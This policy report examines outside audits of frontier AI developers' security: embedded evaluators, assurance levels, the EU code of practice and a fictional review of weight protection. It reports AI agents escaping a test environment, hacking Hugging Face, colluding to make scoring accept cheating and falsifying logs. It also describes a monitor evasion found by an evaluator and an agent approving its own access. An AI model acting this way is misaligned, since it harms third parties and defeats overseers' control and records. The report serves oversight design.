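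People who test AI models and people who audit companies tend to have different skills. Model testers know how to draw out a dangerous ability, while professional auditors know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. Judging whether a spy could copy the weights requires security specialists, whom companies can already hire from an established penetration-testing industry. Brundage and colleagues suggest that one lead auditor take responsibility for the whole examination and bring in specialists as needed. If a developer hires its security testers separately, the lead auditor should still see their findings. Otherwise, both teams could miss a threat such as poisoned training data.

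Auditors also need criteria to audit against, and Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted ones for frontier AI that were detailed enough. They propose an accreditation programme and a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of listed American companies since the accounting scandals at Enron and other firms. SAFA, the industry's planned standards body, might take on some of this work, and California has passed laws to create a validation process for AI auditors. For now, each company that signed the accord can decide for itself whether an auditor is good enough.

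### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In September 2026, shortly before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the pledges. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators access like an employee's.

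Two short assessments of this kind had already taken place. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so that the monitor was much less likely to check it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another flaw, which had left some agents unmonitored, within 24 hours of hearing about it.

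The trial shows that an outsider with good access can quickly find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed. But it was a single visit, with another tentatively planned, and it covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring. The second assessment, at OpenAI, was an investigation after an attack. Neither company is confirmed to have since started the arrangement it promised.

### Six days at OpenAI

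In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confined environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

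The reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could clear up questions and fix limitations in earlier drafts. They asked how the company had assembled the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of the agents' transcripts.

From this material they could work out a good deal about what the agents had done and why. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate had used an unauthorised message board. In a summary the next day, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents had worked together for days to make the test's scoring system accept cheating, and had tried to tamper with logs. One of their main motives seems to have been to understand how the scoring worked.

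The reviewers could not question the model involved, so they could not test how it would have acted in slightly different circumstances. They also could not look directly at the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI also decided which days counted as part of the incident.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except an agreed description of its scope and terms. The reviewers therefore stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. This is a useful safeguard because readers who trust the reviewers can trust the report without having to trust OpenAI's choice of what to cut.

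According to The Decoder, METR says investigators conducting a fuller investigation would need to establish which safeguards were active and whether the agents had tried to deceive people. They would also look for the training runs that had encouraged the behaviour and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, although a narrower first review could give the public basic facts sooner.

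The six-day review was a narrow one of this kind. It concerned the agents' conduct, so it does not show how well OpenAI protects its weights from theft. A theft would also be harder to investigate in one respect, because human thieves do not normally leave a transcript of their reasoning.

### How much an assessor must see

Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels that connect what an auditor can see to what the auditor can conclude. They give their cost estimates with "very high uncertainty".

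| Level | What the auditor sees | Time and rough cost | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of a model through an interface, some internal documents and a few key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard tests found no dangerous ability | Any deliberate concealment, and practices that differ from the documents |
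| 2, moderate | Some of the model's inner workings, sample logs, incident records and staff from several departments | Months; $1 million or more | The company followed its stated policy in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and skilled fraud |
| 3, high | Everything about the models, with authority to examine any system or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools or the hardware |
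| 4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice by several teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The first level does little to protect against theft, because the auditor mostly has to accept what the company says about itself. At the second level, an auditor should notice basic security failures. Auditors would not verify every important part of the company's security themselves until the third level.

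On the scale, examinations become deeper, broader and longer at the same time, but METR's visit to Anthropic was deep, narrow and short. Such a visit can prove that a flaw exists. If METR had found nothing, however, the visit would have revealed little about the rest of the company.

Charnock and colleagues want to make embedded assessments continuous, so that evaluators can follow changes and check whether repairs last. The evaluators would use the company's live systems, staff and internal records. For instance, an evaluator could read a policy on access to the weights, ask engineers how they obtain access in practice, and try the controls directly. Comparing the sources can correct a false impression left by any one of them. The NRC provides a precedent for a permanent presence, as it keeps at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant. However, those inspectors work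 for a regulator, while embedded evaluators would be there under a contract with the company.

Even this proposal treats protecting the weights from theft as an extension, though a high-priority one, which evaluators might first try out for a fixed period. Charnock and colleagues recommend beginning with how a company monitors and restricts its AI agents and whether its models behave as intended. Four of the eight authors also worked on the paper by Brundage and colleagues, so the two papers' similar recommendations are not independent support.

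Deeper access also adds risk, because an assessor who can reach a company's secrets is another person for spies to target. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, sets out a matrix of six types of access and seven types of risk that is meant to make this risk easier to manage. With the shallowest access, an evaluator only sends a model questions and reads its answers. Deeper forms include access to the model's internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. The risks include theft or manipulation of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work has ended.

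The report rates the severity of the risk for each combination, then suggests precautions and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both. A developer could use the matrix to grant an assessor the access a particular question requires, until a set date, instead of refusing access altogether. However, the matrix rates only the danger of giving access, not how strong a conclusion that access would support. A developer that looked only at the dangers would always have a reason to show less, so it needs to weigh them against the kind of assurance Brundage and colleagues describe.

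The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, and are only indicative. Google supported the project and has an obvious interest in how much access outsiders expect. The work also covers only evaluations of closed models, not examinations of whole companies.

Working on site removes some of these dangers. The evaluator uses the company's own devices and does not need a remote-access password that a thief could steal. But an evaluator in the office may overhear unrelated secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest separate rooms, background checks, logs of what the evaluator opens and limits on which notes may leave the building. If the company controls the notes too tightly, though, readers may doubt that the evaluator was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

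### Who pays

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but even with that rule, an auditor hoping for another contract has a reason to be lenient. At their third assurance level, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay. In January 2026 they called for progress towards such arrangements by the end of the year. INPO is a partial example, since nuclear operators pay it regular dues instead of hiring a reviewer for each visit.

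Auditors in other industries also try not to depend too heavily on one client. A common threshold is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. A specialist in frontier AI could easily exceed that because it has few possible clients. A large accounting firm could easily stay below it, but would probably have to bring in much of the technical expertise. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher threshold.

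Many experts own shares in the companies they might assess, but excluding them all could leave too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares at short notice, so an expert who is willing to sell might still have to wait before leading an audit.

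### Who picks

A company that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one, and can invite reviewers when it expects a good result. Regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents, would make it harder to choose a favorable time. Unannounced visits would make it harder still, but they are difficult to arrange when assessors need background checks and supervised access. Standard contracts would guarantee every auditor the same minimum access, so that a company could not reward a firm for asking to see less.

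Evaluators who stay long at a company may grow too close to its staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join the company or one of its competitors. Certain senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have examined. Waiting periods make it harder to recruit from an already small pool of experts, and rotation means each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

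### Who may publish

In the accord's four promises, companies commit to having assessors report to a committee of the company's board, but not to publishing anything. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter, with the evaluators in control of the text. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether any cuts affected their conclusions. Amodei has proposed similar limits for Anthropic, but his list of permitted removals includes commercially sensitive information, which a company could interpret broadly.

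METR has already published one report on several developers without needing their approval, but it removed some supporting context and did not mark every omission. A weaker arrangement would let a company withdraw and block the findings, so the public would learn only that a review had taken place. More companies might then agree to take part, but customers could assume that a company had done well just because it had been reviewed.

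Companies also have legal reasons for caution. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer may fear that a frank account of its weaknesses will end up in a lawsuit. Even if a report must omit details of how a company protects its weights, a public summary could state which class of attacker the assessors considered, what they were allowed to examine and how many serious problems remained unresolved.

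Publication will not help much with a flaw too dangerous to describe, so assessors also need someone to report it to if the company does not fix it. METR's report on its visit to Anthropic describes no formal procedure for such reports. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body with the power to act. They acknowledge that developers may be less willing to invite evaluators who can report them to the government.

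## The European Union's code of practice: a voluntary text with a law behind it

The companies that signed the White House accord face no set penalty if they break it. Most of them have also made voluntary promises in the European Union, where the promises are a way to meet a legal duty. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that fail to meet that duty.

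### A vague duty and a detailed code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes a security duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that the models' advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, these providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't define "adequate".

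A code of practice from July 2025 gives the detail. Independent experts wrote it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission accepted it as an adequate way for providers to show compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the chapter that deals with theft and a statement by the chapter's chairs. The chairs had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties.

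*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the law. A formal European standard would give companies more certainty, because the Commission would have to presume that companies meeting the standard complied with the law on the points it covered. Until the EU publishes one, companies can rely on the code.

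### Which attackers a signatory must plan for

Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code describes the outsiders as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

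This is almost the same attacker as RAND's OC3, the class that SL3 is meant to withstand. But signatories don't have to reach any RAND level, and the code mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance they can compare their security with. The code's measures also don't all correspond to one level. Confidential computing, which the code includes "as appropriate", belongs to SL4.

The code's broad definition of insiders includes senior managers, disgruntled researchers, industrial spies who have taken jobs at the company, and AI models that copy themselves out. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, but the code has no such exception. A signatory with a security goal that narrow would have to explain how it still meets the code.

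The code initially leaves each developer to decide whether its security goal should cover spies working for states. The goal must include "other expected threat actors", given what the company's models can do now and what it expects them to do later. A developer whose model could carry out serious cyberattacks would find it hard to argue that no foreign intelligence service wants it. But the code sets no minimum level of protection against a state.

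A company doesn't have to protect a model this way if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The commitment also ends once the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them. The code doesn't separately protect research secrets.

### The measures, and who tests them

The code lists security measures in five groups. The most basic group contains measures common to well-run companies, such as multifactor authentication, regular software updates and filters for fraudulent emails. The other four groups are more specific to AI developers.

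| Purpose | Measures on the list | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Protect stored weights | Register every device and place that holds them, encrypt them, and raise an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device | Where confidential computing is appropriate |
| Control access while the weights are in use | Authorise each person and program, recheck the permissions at least every six months, and limit how fast data can come out | How many people may have less restricted access |
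| Guard against insiders | Check the backgrounds of people who could reach the weights, run models in confined environments, and look for tampering in training data | How deep the background checks go |
| Test the defences | Attack them frequently, test the integrity of staff, reward outsiders who find flaws, and keep a team to respond to alarms | How often to test, and whether to bring in outside reviewers |

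An assessor could test several of these directly, for example by searching for unregistered copies of the weights or for employees who still have access after moving to another job. But the list doesn't include an isolated network or two-person approval for copying weights, both of which are in the draft SL5 standard.

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, as long as it justifies the choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It can also introduce the measures in stages as its models become more capable. The Commission's *General FAQ* accepted that signatories might need time to put the security measures in place, because the code came out only weeks before the legal duties began. This flexibility is reasonable for companies with different buildings and hardware, but someone has to test whether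 a substitute works as well as the listed measure.

The code gives outside reviewers a much smaller role in security than in model testing. Signatories must have independent experts test a model for systemic risks unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they have looked for qualified testers and found none. For security, the code calls for regular independent reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the signatory judges whether its own experts are good enough. A developer with a large security team will usually be able to say that they are, so it could follow the code without any outsider ever trying to steal its weights.

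### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has made the same security commitments as the others but must find its own way to comply with the rules on transparency and copyright. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list.

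Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. Meta still had to protect its models. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". It can use different controls, but it must persuade officials that they are adequate without an agreed list to point to.

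The Commission says signing reduces paperwork and gives companies more legal certainty. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, signatories should also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The law supports the claim about fines, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting them. Less scrutiny is harder to defend, since a signature shows only what a company has promised.

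### What signatories file and what the public sees

Before a signatory releases a model in the EU, it must give the AI Office a report that states its Security Goal, describes its protections and explains how they meet the goal. If outsiders have reviewed its security, it must include their reports as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It can remove information only where national security law requires it. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

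The public gets much less information than the AI Office. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its defences. The frameworks Anthropic and OpenAI have published suggest what such a summary might look like, but outsiders can't compare them with what the AI Office receives.

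Signatories must also report serious incidents. If someone steals a model's weights, or the model copies itself outside the company's systems, the company must tell the AI Office within five days of learning of the model's involvement. This could give officials information that the company would rather keep quiet, but it cannot help with thefts the company never notices.

The best-known filings so far concern a different kind of incident, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outside organisations. The two companies told the Commission about the attacks before making them public in July 2026, according to officials cited in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They have since filed incident reports, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said these had not given the Commission a complete picture. She said in ECO's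 *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

### What the Commission can do

The legal duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Its powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

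| Article | Power | Limit when the question is theft |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Officials see what the company has recorded and chooses to hand over |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with independent experts if needed, through an API, source code or other technical means | No mention of inspecting buildings or interviewing staff |
| 93 | Request measures, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The general power to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, but the cybersecurity duty is in Article 55 |
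| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company must have broken the rules intentionally or negligently |

The limit in Article 93 makes it harder for the Commission to order a specific security fix. If a developer guarded its weights badly, the Commission could request better protection after an evaluation raised serious concern about a systemic risk. But an evaluation through an API would reveal little about locks, background checks or forgotten backups. The Commission could also threaten a fine or have the model taken off the market, but these are drastic responses to a problem such as a missing alarm.

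The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers if these fail, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. Companies may be franker in these dialogues than in a formal investigation. The dialogues resemble advisory visits, although the AI Office can later fine the company.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. In one set of requests, which covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, the Office asked developers how they protected their models against physical, human and AI-related risks.

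Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, received these security questions. The companies answered, and the AI Office was still analysing their replies in early November. A larger group received separate questions on copyright and training data.

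The Commission's later questions were narrower. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

No decision had followed by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The planned cases concern agents that broke out of tests, so they may not examine defences against theft.

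They could still settle whether the Act covers incidents during internal testing, a question that matters for theft. Lawyers disagree about it, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before their release. But providers must reduce risks that stem from a model's "development", and *Recital 115* in the Act's introductory text (Mishcon de Reya) refers to serious incidents that the "development or use" of a model causes.

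If the narrow reading prevails, the legal duty might not cover a finished model that its developer hasn't released, even though a thief would value it as highly as one on the market. Signatories have promised to protect their models throughout development, so on this point the voluntary code would go further than the law, which is close to what Meta complained about.

### How three American states divide the work

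US states have assigned the checks to different parties. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, so developers there won't be able to rely only on their own experts. The audits will help protect against theft if the auditors examine access to the weights as well as the models' behaviour.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 create a state process for validating auditors, which could keep out unqualified firms but doesn't set a standard for how well developers must guard their weights. New York's RAISE Act relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their own safety frameworks, including how they secure their models, and report serious incidents to the state. State officials can act if a developer breaks these rules.

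### Does the law make the code work?

The best argument for legal backing is that, without it, European officials depended on each company's goodwill for access to models. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model with strong cyber abilities. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials about its Mythos model without agreeing to give access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Now a developer risks a fine if it refuses to answer questions, refuses to provide access, or gives misleading answers. This risk makes a statement to the AI Office more credible than the same statement in a company's blog post.

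The law also makes these promises harder to abandon than a developer's own pledges. A company can stop following the EU code, but it would then have to prove in some other way that its protection was adequate.

Critics can reply that the system mostly produces documents. Each company chooses much of its Security Goal, describes its own defences and decides whether it needs outside reviewers. Like the chemical industry's certificates, a model report could confirm that procedures exist without making anything more secure. Signing the code didn't prevent the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. But those incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines, so they don't show whether enforcement works.

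Some developers want industry to write more of the detail. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that practices developed by companies under government oversight can keep up with new risks and prevent a "race to the bottom". The code already works partly this way, because signatories can substitute better measures as they find them. The limited testing of these measures by anyone outside the company is a bigger problem than who writes them.

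The AI Office has few people to do so. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026, according to Agence Europe, and those 40 covered far more than protection against theft. The code's chairs had supported expanding the safety unit to 100. They also recommended higher pay and faster hiring, because officials compete with AI companies for the same experts.

Even a small office could ask for better evidence of security than another description of a developer's policies. It could request the results of the developer's break-in exercises, compare the register of stored weights with the access logs, and ask why the developer thought it needed no outside review. Officials who never visit could still miss a false record, so they also need to hear from employees who know what happens in practice. The code's chairs recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers to report anonymously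 to the AI Office.

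## Which features carry over to AI developers

The European code lets a developer with enough in-house expertise test its own defences. Nuclear operators, grid companies and chemical manufacturers mostly came to use outside reviewers, but they chose different reviewers and attached different consequences to a bad finding.

### The cases side by side

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who reviews | Who sees the report | What follows from a bad finding | Evidence of effect |
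|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA security missions | IAEA staff and experts from member states | Experts from other countries, with the host's consent | The host and the IAEA | Advice that the host may ignore | Some hosts changed their rules; no data on theft or sabotage |
| INPO evaluations | INPO and the nuclear industry | INPO staff and specialists from other utilities | The company, INPO and the insurer | Corrections, pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance | Plants improved greatly, but other causes may explain much of it |
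| NERC audits | Industry drafts and votes; a federal regulator approves | Regional bodies | The company and the bodies that enforce the standards | Fines | No comparison group; little data on security |
| Transmission Forum reviews | Reviewers rely on good practice among members | Specialists from other grid companies | The host company | Advice | Growing membership, but no published results |
| Responsible Care | The chemical industry's association | The companies themselves; outside auditors since 2005 | The company and its auditor; the public sees the certificate | At first almost nothing; now possible loss of the certificate | Fewer accidents in one study; no faster cuts in emissions; no detectable gain from auditors |
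| CFATS, until 2023 | The Department of Homeland Security | Federal inspectors | The site and the government | Orders to correct the problem | Inspection records too unreliable to judge |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with comments from companies | The developer, with outsiders if its own expertise is inadequate | The AI Office; the public may see a summary | Questions from officials and possibly a fine | Too early to tell |
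| White House accord | Each company, for now | An auditor the company hires | A committee of the company's board | No set penalty | None yet |

There is no good evidence that any arrangement in the table made theft less likely. The case for copying a feature therefore depends on why it worked and whether AI developers meet the same conditions.

In several ways, these features don't carry over to AI developers. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, they compete directly, and their methods change within months. A reviewer could learn a valuable secret without copying a file. Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. AI agents also now do much of the developers' daily work.

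### A shared graded standard

INPO's ratings mattered to chief executives because INPO judged every plant by the same criteria and everyone knew what a 1 or a 5 meant. RAND's security levels could serve the same purpose for AI, but some developers borrow from RAND without committing to a level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company no marks for measurable security thresholds. The company had promised to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", but set no figure that a reviewer could test.

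Rapid change is less of an obstacle to a security standard than to a standard for model behaviour. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that the results of model tests go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. They expect findings about access controls and logging to last longer, and findings about who makes decisions to last longest. A standard that specifies the attacker to defend against and the evidence required, but leaves the choice of controls open, should therefore remain usable for several generations of models.

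A graded standard carries over, but ranking the companies would be risky. INPO can show a chief executive how a plant ranks among dozens of others. With only a dozen developers, rivals and thieves could easily guess which one came last.

### Invited teams

The IAEA waits for an invitation because governments would not accept its experts on any other terms. An invitation makes the experts welcome, but it also lets the host decide when they come. Delay can be riskier for an AI developer than for a power station, because a developer that invites reviewers after a theft cannot get its weights back, while a power station that invites them late may still be able to repair a worn part before it fails.

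A standing invitation, with regular visits and a list of events that trigger extra visits, would deal with much of this problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a serious incident, a failed safety control or a change in what AI agents are allowed to do. Most of these events are visible only inside the company, so reviewers would still depend on the developer to report them promptly.

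### Peers as reviewers

Peer review is the hardest feature to transfer, because AI developers are direct rivals and many nuclear utilities were not. Developers have some interest in one another's security, since a major theft could bring stricter rules for everyone, but they can also benefit when a competitor's secrets leak. A rival's engineer who spent two weeks on site as a reviewer might learn a training technique and use it later without meaning any harm. There are so few developers that almost everyone with current experience of the work is employed by a competitor.

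Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators who face strict waiting periods before they can join a competitor may be less of a risk than the developer's own staff, who may be free to move to one directly. This is a good argument for using independent specialists, but it doesn't cover reviewers who return to their jobs at a rival when the visit ends.

Developers could recruit reviewers from banks and telecommunications companies instead of from rival developers, since these companies also have to keep capable attackers out of valuable systems. The reviewers would need help to understand AI training, but much of the work, such as checking who holds which permissions, would be familiar. Rivals' staff could still join discussions that reveal little, such as how to run an emergency drill.

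### Confidential reports and graded findings

INPO's confidential reports have consequences because the insurer also receives them, whereas the host of an IAEA review can ignore the report. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports the argument that INPO's system also depends on the industry's constant fear of stricter regulation.

AI developers have no equivalent insurer, though the bills before Congress may give them some of the same fear. Confidentiality carries over if at least one reader besides management can act on the findings. A committee of independent directors is the easiest such reader to arrange. An insurer or a large customer would have more leverage, and either could see the grades without the details that would help an attacker.

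Grading the findings is easy to adopt, and security testers already rank weaknesses by severity. But the IAEA's grades would need changing, because they mainly reflect which document a finding is based on. For model weights, the grade should reflect what an attacker could reach. An open path to a complete copy of the weights needs closing within hours, because the loss would be permanent, while an outdated policy can wait a month. Reviewers also shouldn't average the grades into a single score, because a developer with excellent guards can still easily lose its weights through one open path.

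### Planned follow-up

INPO's teams return whether or not the company asks. The IAEA recommends three to five years between a mission and its follow-up, which would be far too long for an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release about every 110 days, or roughly ten in three years.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding include the assumptions behind it and lapse when they no longer hold. For example, a finding that an isolated network protects the weights would lapse when the developer connected a new data centre. Reviewers could then use regular reviews for matters that change slowly, such as who may overrule the security team, and automated checks for settings that change every week. Follow-up carries over, but must be more frequent than in any of the older industries.

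### Access to the chief executive

INPO's team leaders present their results to the chief executive in person. *Safety is not proprietary*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, supports reporting at this level. It says the critical element that safer high-risk companies have in common is a commitment to safety by the chief executive and the board.

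Findings may be softened as they pass through several layers of management. Brundage and colleagues describe what happened at Boeing before two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the aviation regulator's interests inside the company. In internal surveys, 39 per cent reported undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

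Private briefings would be easy to arrange with so few developers, but they may not be enough. Peach Bottom's executives heard INPO's warnings in person, and the plant still failed. An AI developer's chief executive also has to weigh strict security against the speed of research. The board should therefore hear the same briefing. INPO's other method, in which executives explain their plants' poor performance to one another, would work badly for AI developers because they would be describing their security flaws to rivals.

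### AI agents among the insiders

None of the older reviews had to cover software that works like an employee. At an AI developer, reviewers need to know which files and passwords each agent can reach, who approved that access, and whether the agent can approve its own requests. They can't settle these questions by interviewing staff, because staff may not know the answers.

Reviewers may not be able to rely on an AI developer's logs. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, according to Charnock and colleagues. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that falsified the record of their actions. Reviewers therefore need a second record that agents cannot alter, such as a count of outgoing data kept by separate hardware. They also need money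 for computing, since the investigators' AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

### A review from request to follow-up

Fenwick AI is a fictional developer, and all the figures about it are invented. In January its chief executive asks an independent review body to examine how well the company protects its model weights. The two agree that the defences should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, the attackers RAND's SL3 is meant to protect against.

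The reviewers draft the scope, which covers every place that holds weights, including backups, as well as staff vetting and the permissions of AI agents. Fenwick can remove an item only by giving a written reason, which will be included in the report. Fenwick asks to leave out a small research office, and the reviewers agree after confirming that nobody can reach the weights from there.

A former bank auditor leads the team of seven. The others include network specialists, an expert on vetting and an expert on AI agents. None of them works for a competitor, and all agree to wait a year before joining one. An engineer from a competitor visits for one afternoon to discuss emergency drills, in a meeting room outside the secure area.

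Before the visit, Fenwick sends its policies and a list of the 400 accounts, programs and physical keys that give someone access to the weights or to a system that holds them. The team then works on site for two weeks, using Fenwick's laptops in a locked room. The team's accounts expire automatically on the last day, because Hurel and colleagues list access that continues after the work ends among the main risks of letting evaluators in.

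The reviewers pick 30 access routes at random. For each, they compare what the policy allows, who approved the access, and what happens when the account holder tries to copy a test file. One engineer moved to another team eight months ago and no longer needs access to the weights, but her account still has it.

The reviewers ask why and learn that Fenwick removes access when people leave the company but not when they change jobs within it. Fenwick then checks the whole list and finds 11 more faulty routes, for a total of 12.

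### What a sample of 30 can find

The reviewers were fairly lucky. The chance that their sample left out the first faulty route was 370 in 400. If it did, the chance that it also left out the second was 369 in 399, and so on for all 12. Multiplying the 12 fractions gives a chance of about 0.39 of missing every faulty route, so the chance of finding at least one was about 61 per cent.

| Faulty routes among 400 | Chance of finding at least one in 30 tests | Chance in 90 tests |
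|---|---|---|
| 12 | 61% | 96% |
| 3 | 21% | 54% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 22.5% |

If only one route had been faulty, the reviewers would probably have missed it even with three times as many tests. They would have had to test 380 of the 400 routes to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Random checks are good at finding widespread weakness, which usually has a common cause that the company can fix, but they are poor at finding a single hole, even though one is enough for a thief.

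A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If 36 of the 400 routes were faulty, a sample of 30 would miss them all about one time in 20. Reviewers can reduce this risk by testing every route that leads to a complete copy of the weights and sampling only the rest.

The arithmetic also assumes that the list is complete. A forgotten backup that isn't on the list can't be sampled.

Targeted attack exercises help with both problems. Attackers look for the weakest point and combine small flaws that seem harmless separately, rather than choosing routes at random or working from the company's list. At Fenwick, a separate team of attackers spends two months trying to reach the weights. The team finds that an AI maintenance agent can approve its own request to restore an old backup, a route that the list of 400 had left out.

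A failed attack exercise proves much less than a successful one, especially about security against spies. Brundage and colleagues point out that a real state attacker might succeed where a realistic imitation failed. An attack exercise also can't show how common a fault is, so Fenwick needed the random sample too.

### Findings, repairs and the return visit

The lead reviewer presents the results to Fenwick's chief executive and, the next day, to the independent directors. Three findings matter most.

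| Finding | Grade | Repair date | Proof of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent can approve its own request to restore a backup of the weights | Critical | 24 hours | The attackers try again and fail |
| Twelve routes stay open after staff change jobs | Serious | Close the routes within a day; change the transfer process within 30 days | Reviewers check every job change since the repair |
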